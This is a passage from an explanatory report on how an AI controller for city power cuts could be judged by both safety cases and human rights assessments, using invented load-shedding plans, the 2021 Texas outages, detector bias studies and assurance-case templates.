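Now suppose 2,000 people in the city depend on ventilators or other electrical equipment at home, and each hour without power gives each of them a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. If they live evenly across the city, either plan adds two expected deaths. If 1,200 of them live in the districts that Plan B disconnects, perhaps because the accessible flats are there, Plan B adds six instead of two.

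| Test | Equipment users live evenly across the city | 1,200 of the 2,000 live in the Plan B districts |
|---|---|---|
| Total risk | No difference: 7 expected deaths each | Favours Plan A, by 7 expected deaths to 11 |
| Limit on individual risk | Rejects both plans for equipment users | Same |
| Equality review | Asks for special arrangements under both plans | Also objects to Plan B unless the operator can justify it |
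| Proportionality test | Probably favours Plan A, with protection for equipment users | Favours Plan A more strongly |

The most urgent problem is that equipment users face risks far above the individual limit under both plans, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying under Plan A and 1 in 200 under Plan B. As with the frail tenants, the analyst has to assess these people separately to see this, because the average risk across all 200,000 residents under Plan B is about 1 in 18,000 even with the extra deaths, which is within the limit.

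Both traditions then lead to the same remedy. Giving all 2,000 people a €1,500 battery that lasts 10 hours would cost €3 million. Under Plan A, the batteries would be expected to save two lives in the first shortage, worth €5 million at €2.5 million each, so they pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Under Plan B, they would run out 40 hours before the outage ended.

### Who lost power in Texas?

In February 2021 a winter storm left Texas short of electricity, and the grid operator ordered power cuts to prevent a collapse. At the peak, about 4.5 million homes and businesses had no power. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods* cites an estimate of 227 million customer-hours lost, or about 50 hours each, though the average is lower if other customers lost power at different times. Texas therefore looked much more like Plan B than Plan A, although people rather than an AI system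 chose which circuits to cut.

Lee, Maron and Mostafavi (2022) studied Harris County, which includes Houston, in *Community-scale big data reveals disparate impacts of the Texas winter storm*. They could not get detailed outage records from the power company, so they looked for drops in mobile phone activity across 786 census tracts. Outages appeared more extensive and longer in tracts with low incomes or large shares of Black or Hispanic residents. The method is indirect, and phone activity also drops when people leave home to stay with relatives.

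Other kinds of data also show a racial gap. *Disaster Response and Equity*, from the National Center for Disaster Preparedness, describes a survey by researchers at Columbia and Stanford in which Black households had 1.7 times the odds of white households of losing power for at least 24 hours in a row. An early analysis of satellite images, announced by UMass Amherst, found that areas with a high minority population were four times as likely to lose power as mostly white ones. More detailed satellite work later lowered this to between 1.5 and 3 times. It also found that richer areas were more likely to lose power, which conflicts with the Houston result. The racial gap is fairly well supported, though its size is uncertain, and the evidence on income is mixed.

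None of this shows that anyone meant to discriminate. Utilities had planned to rotate the cuts, but the shortage was so deep that they had few circuits left to rotate after protecting those with hospitals and other critical users. People who happened to live on a hospital's circuit kept their heating. A safety engineer would approve of protecting the hospital, but someone applying a proportionality test would also ask whether the utility could have fitted switches to separate the hospital from its neighbours.

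The Texas figures also provide a rough check on the death rate assumed for the invented city. At 2.5 people per customer, Texans lost about 570 million person-hours of power. Lee, Maron and Mostafavi report at least 146 deaths from hypothermia, or at least one for every 3.9 million person-hours. The assumed rate of one per 2 million is within a factor of two of that, and the hypothermia count excludes people the storm killed in other ways.

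### What does a fairer plan cost?

In the invented city, Plan A is no more expensive than Plan B, but that is seldom the case in real networks. For example, *Equity-aware Load Shedding Optimization* (2024) points out that algorithms that minimise the power lost in the lines tend to disconnect remote places first, because sending power further wastes more of it. Researchers call the efficiency that an operator gives up to avoid such results the "price of fairness", and the review *Fairness for distribution network operations and planning* (2026) recommends making it explicit.

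Estimates of this price vary widely. In *Optimal Rotational Load Shedding via Bilinear Integer Programming* (2018), giving each zone the same number of one-hour outages cost 29% more than the cheapest plan. Mao, Mehrani and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring Power Fairly*, simulated 24 hours of repairs on a small test network after a disaster. The cheapest plan left one area completely without power for 17 hours, while the plan that most helped the worst-served areas cut this to 10 hours. The fairer plans cost 52% to 88% more than the cheapest, but the amount of demand served fell by only about 6% to 10%.

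Among the fairness rules that study tested without a cap on extra cost, the strictest was also the least expensive, so an operator can't assume that stricter fairness always costs more. When the researchers capped the extra cost, they found a plan that cost 9% more than the cheapest and closed about 43% of the gap for the worst-served place. They also gave each place a random vulnerability score from 1 to 5, and some plans gave priority to vulnerable places while still protecting the worst-served ones. But in a real city, vulnerable people often live near each other, on the same few lines.

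Fairness can even appear to reduce unserved demand. In *Human-Aware Power Restoration for Fair Outage Experience in Distribution Systems* (2026), a fairness-based method left about 2% of demand unserved over a simulated month, compared with about 12% for a method that assigned repairs by distance. The difference is probably due more to the weakness of the distance rule than to fairness, since the fairness-based method was not compared with the most efficient plan available.

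*Fairly Extreme* (Sundar, Deka and Bent, 2023) simulated 9,765 combinations of damaged lines on a network with ten loads (groups of customers). It measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 when all loads lose the same amount of power and 1 when a single load bears the whole outage. Minimising the total power cut gave an average index of 0.86. Doubling the weight on two priority loads lowered this only to 0.85, because the cuts moved to other loads instead of spreading out. Giving vulnerable customers a higher weight may therefore protect them without making the plan any fairer to everyone else.

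Sundar and colleagues then required a minimum level of equality. At a strict setting, the total outage in the worst scenario was five times the minimum, and in about 18% of scenarios no plan could meet the requirement. If a storm has cut the only line to a village, the operator can make outages more equal only by disconnecting people elsewhere. An equality target that measures only the gap could require those cuts, but a proportionality test would reject them because they help nobody.

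Perfect equality can also be hard to calculate. Three households that need 4, 3 and 3 kilowatts have to take turns using a 5-kilowatt supply, because any two together would exceed it. Each gets power for a third of the day, even though the supply equals half their combined demand. Hartman, Baghel and colleagues (2025), in *Fairly Wired*, proved that finding the plan that does best for the worst-off household belongs to a class of problems with no known fast, exact solution. But for tree-shaped networks, in which power reaches each home by only one path, they found a fast way to get as close to the best plan as the operator likes. Since many local grids have this shape, a regulator could reasonably ask for a plan within, say, 1% of the best.

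Fairness sometimes directly increases danger. Utilities in dry regions sometimes switch off power lines to prevent wildfires, and the riskiest lines may serve the same towns every time. *Sharing the Load* (2022) warns that sharing these outages more fairly may mean keeping a risky line switched on. The researchers first cap the total wildfire risk and then look for a fair plan within that cap. This is sensible, but someone still has to set the cap, and a higher one gives the repeatedly disconnected town more hours of power while increasing the risk to people who live where a fire would start.

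### Total risk against individual claims

Suppose rotation is less efficient, so that Plan A leaves everyone without power for 15 hours, while Plan B stays the same. Suppose also that the equipment users now have longer-lasting batteries, so they can be left out of the comparison. Plan A causes 7.5 expected deaths and Plan B causes five, so a calculation of total risk favours Plan B.

Someone who compares individual claims can still prefer Plan A. The strongest complaint against it comes from a person who loses 15 hours, while under Plan B 200,000 people would each lose 50. As in Scanlon's transmitter-room example, many smaller burdens don't add up to outweigh a much larger one. Those who compare total harm reply that the extra 2.5 deaths would also happen to individuals with claims, and nobody has a stronger claim than someone who would die.

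Both principles give strange results if applied without limit. Comparing only the largest complaint would favour cutting power to the whole city for 49 hours over cutting it to a fifth of the city for 50, even though about 20 more people would die. Looking only at the total would let the operator disconnect one estate for the entire winter if that lowered the total by a single person-hour. Most people would choose something in between, but neither a safety case nor a rights assessment specifies how much weight to give the largest complaint against the total.

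Whether a lottery solves the problem depends on whether people's situations are compared before or after the draw. If the operator draws the 200,000 at random before each shortage, everyone starts with the same one-in-five chance of being cut off for 50 hours, so nobody has more to complain about than anyone else. But in the forty-fifth hour, a family in a freezing flat may take little comfort from the fairness of the draw, especially if the operator could have rotated the cuts.

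### Why missing a child is both kinds of fault

Pedestrian detectors find people in camera images so that a vehicle can brake for them. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight detectors on 8,311 street images. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. At night, they missed 63.2% of children and 37.7% of adults. One likely reason is that children take up less of the image. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandao, 2019) had already found that all 24 leading detectors of the time missed children more often than adults.

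If a car's detector misses children more often than adults, it has a safety fault because the car won't brake for a child it doesn't detect. It also has a rights fault because children face more danger than adults due to their age, which they can't change. A missed child is evidence in both assessments, and a better detector could solve both problems.

A safety case that gave only an average miss rate could hide the higher rate for children. Children made up 591 of the 20,115 people whose age Li and colleagues labelled, so the overall miss rate was about 24.3%, barely higher than the rate for adults. Even the two most accurate detectors, which missed about 5% of adults, missed about 26% of children. Suppose an update to such a detector reduces the adult rate to 3% but raises the child rate to 30%. If three of every 100 pedestrians are children, the overall rate falls from 5.6% to 3.8%, and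 the update looks like an improvement. An equality review could accept a detector that missed 26% of both adults and children, because the two rates would be equal.

The evidence on skin tone is less clear than early headlines suggested. King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (August 2023) reported major race-based differences. In the revised version of their study, Li and colleagues found almost no difference on average. The eight detectors missed 29.7% of darker-skinned people and 30.2% of lighter-skinned people, and three of the detectors missed lighter-skinned people significantly more often.

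Results also vary between datasets, perhaps because their images differ in other ways. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* reports better detection of darker-skinned people in one dataset and of lighter-skinned people in another. For one widely used detector, the difference disappeared in images where most of the body was visible. An assessor should therefore test a detector on the roads where it will operate before concluding whether it has a racial gap.

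Some dangerous gaps don't involve a protected group. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) examined almost 195,000 images of pedestrians and found that detectors were biased against people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road. An equality review that checks age, sex and ethnicity would not find this bias, but an engineer should find it by listing the situations in which a car must brake.

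A vehicle can also see someone and decide not to stop. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of 3,157 street scenes and changed only the description of the pedestrian. Qwen-3, a small model, typically chose to stop about 70% of the time, but only 10% of the time for a pedestrian described as paralysed. The larger GPT-4o nearly always stopped, and its decisions varied much less between pedestrians. The researchers tested mostly small models and no commercial driving system, so these figures don't predict what cars will do, but they show why a safety test that never mentions disability could miss a lethal fault.

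### A system that is fair and unsafe

The invented city's operator adopts Plan A, gives batteries to everyone who needs them, publishes the schedule and opens a phone line for complaints. This system might well pass a rights assessment. But the controller and the emergency shutdown get their software updates from the same server, and about once in 50 years a bad update disables both. The grid then collapses and the whole city loses power for 100 hours.

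If each person's risk of death is 1 in 2 million per hour, such a blackout would kill about 50 people, not counting equipment users whose batteries run out. An equality review would find nothing wrong, because everyone loses power for the same 100 hours. The limit on individual risk wouldn't catch the problem either, because 50 deaths every 50 years among a million people gives each person a yearly risk of only 1 in a million.

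A safety case should reject the system for two reasons. First, one bad update can disable the controller and the shutdown together, so the shutdown is not independent protection. Second, HSE's criterion for large accidents says the chance of one that kills 50 people should not exceed 1 in 5,000 a year. This system's chance is 1 in 50 a year, a hundred times the limit.

The Council of Europe's method would rate 50 deaths as an extremely serious harm, but rights assessors start with the people affected, so they might never hear of this one. A resident who attends a consultation can't be expected to know which server updates the emergency shutdown. An engineer has to find that out by tracing the sensors, power supplies and software that the two systems share.

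### Safety regulation as a human rights duty

In European human rights law, that engineer's objection may also be a rights objection. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the case about the fatal methane explosion at an Istanbul rubbish tip, the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life requires governments to regulate dangerous activities as well as act on known dangers. Their rules must cover licensing, operation and supervision, and must make those responsible take practical precautions. The public must also be able to learn about the risks.

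Governments must also respond properly when people die. In this case, an expert report had warned of the methane about two years before the explosion, yet the Turkish courts gave two mayors only suspended fines worth less than €10 each. The Court found that this response also violated the right to life.

A good safety-case regime provides much of what the Court requires, including a search for hazards, a duty to control them and a regulator with power to intervene. If a government let AI run a city's grid without comparable rules, and people died in a blackout that the authorities should have foreseen, the government could be violating the right to life even if the AI treated everyone equally. Safety regulation therefore fulfils part of a government's duty to protect rights, but only part, because even an excellent safety case for the grid can omit who sees the smart-meter data.

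The ruling helps much less in choosing between Plan A and Plan B. The government owes the duty to all one million residents under either plan, and the Court accepts that authorities have to set priorities with limited resources. The European Convention's ban on discrimination rules out some grounds for choosing districts, such as their residents' ethnicity. But if the districts are alike, the ruling doesn't establish whether 15 hours for everyone is better than 50 hours for a fifth of the city.

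In a more extreme case in 2006, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner to save people on the ground, partly because the state would be using innocent passengers as a mere means of saving others. That reasoning doesn't transfer easily to a power shortage, because the operator doesn't intend anyone's death and some people will lose power whichever plan it chooses. A public authority could probably defend either plan in court if it had protected the people at greatest risk and could explain its choice, including why it accepted 2.5 more expected deaths under Plan A or 50 hours without heating for 200,000 people under Plan B.

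## Can one argument cover both safety and rights?

An operator that must show that its grid is safe and explain why it cut power to certain districts could try to do both in one document. Since at least 2021, researchers at the University of York and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, have been structuring claims about ethics, fairness and human rights as safety cases. Their examples come mostly from healthcare and finance.

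### A template from York

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a reusable template whose top claim is that using a system will be ethically acceptable for a stated purpose in a stated setting. "Acceptable" means that nobody affected could reasonably reject the decision to use the system. This idea comes partly from Scanlon, the philosopher who devised the transmitter-room example.

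Four claims from medical ethics support this. The system must bring benefits, avoid unjustified harm, leave people enough control over their own lives, and share the benefits, risks and limits on control fairly. A fifth claim, about transparency, supports the other four. The case lists each group's benefits, remaining risks and limits on control in three tables, which are then used together to judge fairness.

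That judgement first requires that no group bears only risk, and that people who bear risk for little benefit receive compensation. In the template's example, an imaginary robo-taxi service, taxi drivers who might lose their jobs would have to get something in return. Next, the system must not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and affected people, or their representatives, discuss the tables and propose changes until everyone can accept the result.

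Plan B, which cuts off the same fifth of the city for 50 hours, could pass most of these steps. The disconnected residents bear risk but also benefit, because a grid collapse would cut their power too. If they were a cross-section of the city, the plan would not entrench existing inequality. Their main chance to object would be the final discussion, so the outcome depends heavily on who takes part in it.

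The template calls for test results and monitoring as evidence of how likely each benefit or harm is, and suggests consulting people to find out how much it matters to them. Porter and colleagues admit they don't yet know how to measure many of these things, or how much psychological harm or loss of privacy people should have to tolerate.

The first trial on a real system involved Dora, a voice assistant that phones patients after cataract surgery and was in use at 12 NHS trusts. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) reports the lessons from four workshops. Three of the six authors worked for Dora's developer. The medical evidence was fairly strong. In one study, Dora flagged 94% of the patients whom an eye specialist judged to need further care, and cleared 86% of the others.

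The workshops showed that clinicians, whom earlier checks had mostly overlooked, might get the blame for Dora's mistakes despite having little say in whether the hospital used it. The team suggested clearer rules on responsibility, and a call from a person for patients who wanted one. A conventional failure analysis might well have missed this problem with blame. But the team had not yet consulted patient representatives and frontline clinicians, who were supposed to accept the result.

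### The Turing Institute's versions

In *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework*, Leslie, Burr and colleagues (2021) proposed a four-part process to the Council of Europe. The first three parts closely resemble those of HUDERIA, the method the Council later published, but the fourth is an assurance case. It has several goals, such as safety, accountability and fairness, instead of a single top claim. The project team works out which properties the system needs to meet each goal, acts to provide them, and collects evidence of what it did. The document contains templates but no results from a trial.

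HUDERIA ends with a mitigation plan rather than an assurance case. In a plan, the operator can promise batteries to 2,000 people who depend on medical equipment. An assurance case would need delivery records to show that the operator kept that promise, and someone would still have to test whether a battery lasts ten hours in a cold bedroom.

The institute's later method, trustworthy and ethical assurance, can start from any goal of this kind. *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) applies it to software that predicts high blood pressure in people with type 2 diabetes. The top claim is that the software is fair. More specific claims, such as that it doesn't discriminate against marginalised patients, cover its design, development and use. Statistics can support some of these claims, and meeting records can show who took part in the design. This is a worked example, and the claims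 have not been tested in a hospital.

*Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) focuses on gathering evidence from documents that developers often already keep, such as model cards, which describe a model's purpose, test results and limits. New results are then used to update the argument. In the paper's example, the claim is that software for judging the tone of financial news treats richer and poorer parts of the world fairly.

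In a test on Indian news, the public language model FinBERT was 57% accurate, compared with 88% on the data its developers had used. Yet standard fairness measures showed no significant difference between groups. The drop in accuracy doesn't prove bias, because the two sets of articles differ in other ways, but anyone who looked only at the fairness measures would have missed it.

In another check, FinBERT gave a positive label to a report that car registrations had fallen by 97%. Replacing "Europe" with "Asia" or "Africa" did not change the label, which suggested that the model was unreliable rather than unfair. Grid engineers could similarly swap the names of two districts with the same demand and see whether the controller's choice changes.

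The example closest to infrastructure is a detailed simulation of British airspace, built partly by the air traffic company NATS to train and test AI controllers. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) use the Turing method to argue that the simulation is realistic enough for its intended uses. They leave out safety and ethics, which is reasonable because the simulation directs no aircraft. Even for this narrower claim, they say they have mapped the evidence they need but have not yet shown that the claim is true.

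### A combined case for the load-shedding controller

Suppose the invented city's council has decided that power cuts must rotate, so that every district loses power once before any loses it twice. The operator's top claim could be that it is acceptable for this controller to choose which districts lose power in a shortage. The context would include the grid, the software version, the switches the controller can operate and the council's rule. All three branches of the argument must hold, so excellent safety evidence could not make up for a missing remedy.

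| Branch | Claim | Evidence | Who could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The controller's commands keep the rest of the grid stable | Simulated shortages and silent running beside human dispatchers | The energy regulator's engineers and neighbouring grid operators |
| Safety | The emergency shutdown works when the controller is wrong | Shutdown tests and a search for shared sensors, power supplies and update servers | The same engineers and an independent assessor |
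| Distribution | Nobody who depends on medical equipment is cut off for longer than their backup lasts | Battery tests and a customer register checked with hospitals | Patients, doctors and disability groups |
| Distribution | Cuts follow the council's rule, and each exception has a good reason | Outage hours by district and a list of exempt circuits | Residents, journalists and the equality body |
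| Remedy | A person in danger can get help during a cut | Test calls at night and drills in restoring power | Customers and ambulance crews |
| Remedy | A person wrongly cut off can find out why and claim compensation | Stored logs and sample claims filed by outsiders | The consumer ombudsman and the courts |

Working on the branches together can reveal conflicts between them. Rotation gives everyone ten hours without power over a 50-hour shortage. The operator could cut off each fifth of the city once, for ten hours, or five times, for two hours each. Shorter cuts keep homes warmer and let people recharge their batteries, but they need 24 changeovers instead of four. If each changeover has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going badly wrong, the risk over the whole shortage rises from 0.4% to about 2.4%. A team that worked only on distribution might recommend two-hour cuts without knowing about the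 added risk.

The remedy branch also needs engineering. The emergency phone line has to work for a caller who has no electricity, and the nearest mobile mast may be running on a battery too. If the mast fails after three hours, the caller can no longer reach the line just as their flat is getting dangerously cold. Safety engineers would recognise the power cut as a shared cause of failure, but a lawyer checking that the company had a complaints line might not ask about the mast.

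### Four ways to divide the work

Engineers and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether to write a combined case. Writing one has named supporters. The other three positions here are constructed from the best arguments for them and are not the stated views of particular authors.

One option is to leave rights out of the safety case. If rights are included, an assessor with 20 days to examine the controller might spend eight of them reading consultation records and miss the update server that the controller shares with the emergency shutdown. Rights claims are also often less precise than safety claims, and a vague claim can lower the standard of the whole document. But a narrower scope may not prevent such oversights, since the Nimrod's safety case missed the hot pipe even though it covered only safety. Still, anyone who adds rights claims to a safety case should also add the time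 and staff to check them.

A second option is to extend rights assessments to infrastructure and rely on them, for example by ending the exemption in Article 27. The Council of Europe comes closest to this position, since HUDERIA already covers any AI system, but it doesn't propose replacing safety cases. A supporter could argue that the right to life includes physical safety, so a thorough assessment would require the engineers' evidence. It would also start with the people in the city, whom an engineer may think of last. However, a system can go into use without anyone accepting its FRIA, and the people who write the FRIA may not know enough to ask about update servers.

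Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) support one combined case in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. It combines an ethics argument, in which safety is one of several principles, with arguments about the safety of the whole system and of the AI model inside it. They want operators to justify trade-offs openly, so that nobody achieves safety by unjustifiably reducing fairness or people's control over their lives. The choice between two-hour and ten-hour cuts shows why this helps. The objection is that the operator would write both sides of the trade-off, and an operator that has already bought the switches for two-hour cuts can probably make the argument favour two-hour cuts.

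The last option is two documents, with separate reviewers and a shared description of the system. The energy regulator could refuse the controller on safety grounds, and a rights body could refuse it over how it distributes power cuts, so strength on one concern could not make up for weakness on the other. The operator could publish most of the rights document and restrict access to the detailed safety one. But the two documents might come to rest on different assumptions, with engineers testing ten-hour cuts while residents are asked about two-hour ones. To prevent this, any change to the shared description would have to reopen both reviews. Someone would also need the authority to settle the matter if one reviewer insisted on shorter cuts and the other on longer ones.

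For now, two documents are probably better, because most reviewers know only safety or only rights. The operator could still draw the combined tree for its own use and look for conflicts before either reviewer sees the plans.

### Can people challenge a case they aren't allowed to read?

Porter and colleagues accept that transparency can conflict with security, as it would if an operator published a list of a grid's weak points, but their template also requires affected people to judge the system. Residents can't do that from a one-page summary saying the operator takes fairness seriously.

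However, they may not need the whole case. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) compares disputes over automated decisions and finds that access to evidence helped people check the information about themselves, compare their treatment with other people's, and test what happened when the inputs changed. Some of the comparison groups had only three to five cases, so the finding is suggestive at best.

During power cuts, it is fairly safe to let customers check their own records and see outage hours by district. A customer can check whether the company has registered their ventilator without seeing anyone else's record, and the operator can publish outage hours because residents already know when the lights went out. Letting people test the controller is more dangerous, because someone who could run unlimited simulated shortages might learn which switches it would open and how to make it open them. An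 independent tester could instead run scenarios that residents suggest and publish only which districts would lose power.

Outage hours also don't show why an area lost power. The housing estate might lose power every time because an hour there costs less, because its switches are the only ones that work remotely, or because the controller has the wrong demand figures. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes the same difficulty in court, where a system's results can fit several explanations and a claimant needs deeper access to show which is right. Producers of the evidence often resist giving that access by arguing that a general description of the method is enough, or that a human made the final decision. A grid operator could make both arguments and also cite security.

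The operator therefore shouldn't be the only one to decide what is secret. Residents could choose a few engineers who, after passing a security check, would read the full case and report publicly on whether the operator's explanation is true. Residents would have to trust these engineers without seeing everything they saw, but that is easier if residents chose them.

Taking part in a review is not the same as consenting, either. A million people share the grid, and one household can't opt out of the controller that runs it. Porter and colleagues suggest that where individual consent isn't feasible, a regulator that people trust, and that deserves their trust, may consent for them. This would leave the decision to an energy regulator, which may have little training to make it.

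### Can an engineering regulator judge rights?

An engineer can check much of the distribution branch through ordinary technical work, such as counting outage hours, testing batteries and comparing two customer registers. Energy regulators often deal with vulnerable customers already.

Some rights regulators also know the assurance case format. ICO's *Annexe 5*, guidance from Britain's data protection regulator, lists fairness and safety among the goals that such a case can support. Sharing a format makes it easier for safety and rights regulators to read each other's documents, but it doesn't qualify a data protection official to judge an emergency shutdown.

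Exceptions are harder for an engineer to assess. Suppose 3,000 homes keep their heating because they share a hospital's circuit, as some did in Texas. An engineer can confirm that a switch to separate the hospital would cost €80,000 and take six months to install. But it is a question of proportionality whether the operator may put off buying the switch for another winter while everyone else goes without power for longer. The regulator could refer that question to a rights body and agree in advance to follow its answer.

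Hiring an ethicist would help but might not settle such questions. The Dora team included ethics specialists but still couldn't decide whether the limits on clinicians' control were "undue".

### What evidence cannot decide

Kaas and colleagues discuss the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica called it discriminatory because it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white ones. Its defenders replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for defendants of any race. Each side had figures to support its claim under its own definition of fairness, and more data could not have shown which definition the courts should use.

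The same thing can happen with power cuts. Suppose two equally large districts have to share 30 hours without power, and an hour is twice as dangerous in a draughty old estate as in a block of modern flats. If an hour in the flats counts as one unit of danger, three plausible rules give these results:

| Rule | Hours for the flats | Hours for the estate | Total danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal hours | 15 | 15 | 15 + 30 = 45 |
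| Equal danger | 20 | 10 | 20 + 20 = 40 |
| Least total danger | 30 | 0 | 30 + 0 = 30 |

Evidence can show that the estate is twice as dangerous and that the controller follows the chosen rule, but somebody has to choose the rule. Lee and colleagues include "normative" arguments among the types that an AI safety case can use, so this choice has a place in the tree. An engineer who makes it alone, perhaps by accepting the software's default setting, has made a political decision for two districts.

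The city council is a better body to make it, after hearing from people in both. The safety case can then record the council's rule as context, with the date and the reasons, and show that the controller follows it. But a vote doesn't make every rule lawful. If 800,000 residents voted to cut off the same 200,000 every winter, those 200,000 could still go to court, and the operator would need a defence other than the majority's size.

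The York template may set too strict a standard here. Its final discussion should end only when nobody has to make an unpalatable compromise, but in a freezing city that is short of power, every rule is unpalatable to someone. The people in the flats could object to 30 hours and the people on the estate to 15. Keeping the AI out of the control room wouldn't spare either group, because a dispatcher would face the same shortage and have to choose from the same three rules.
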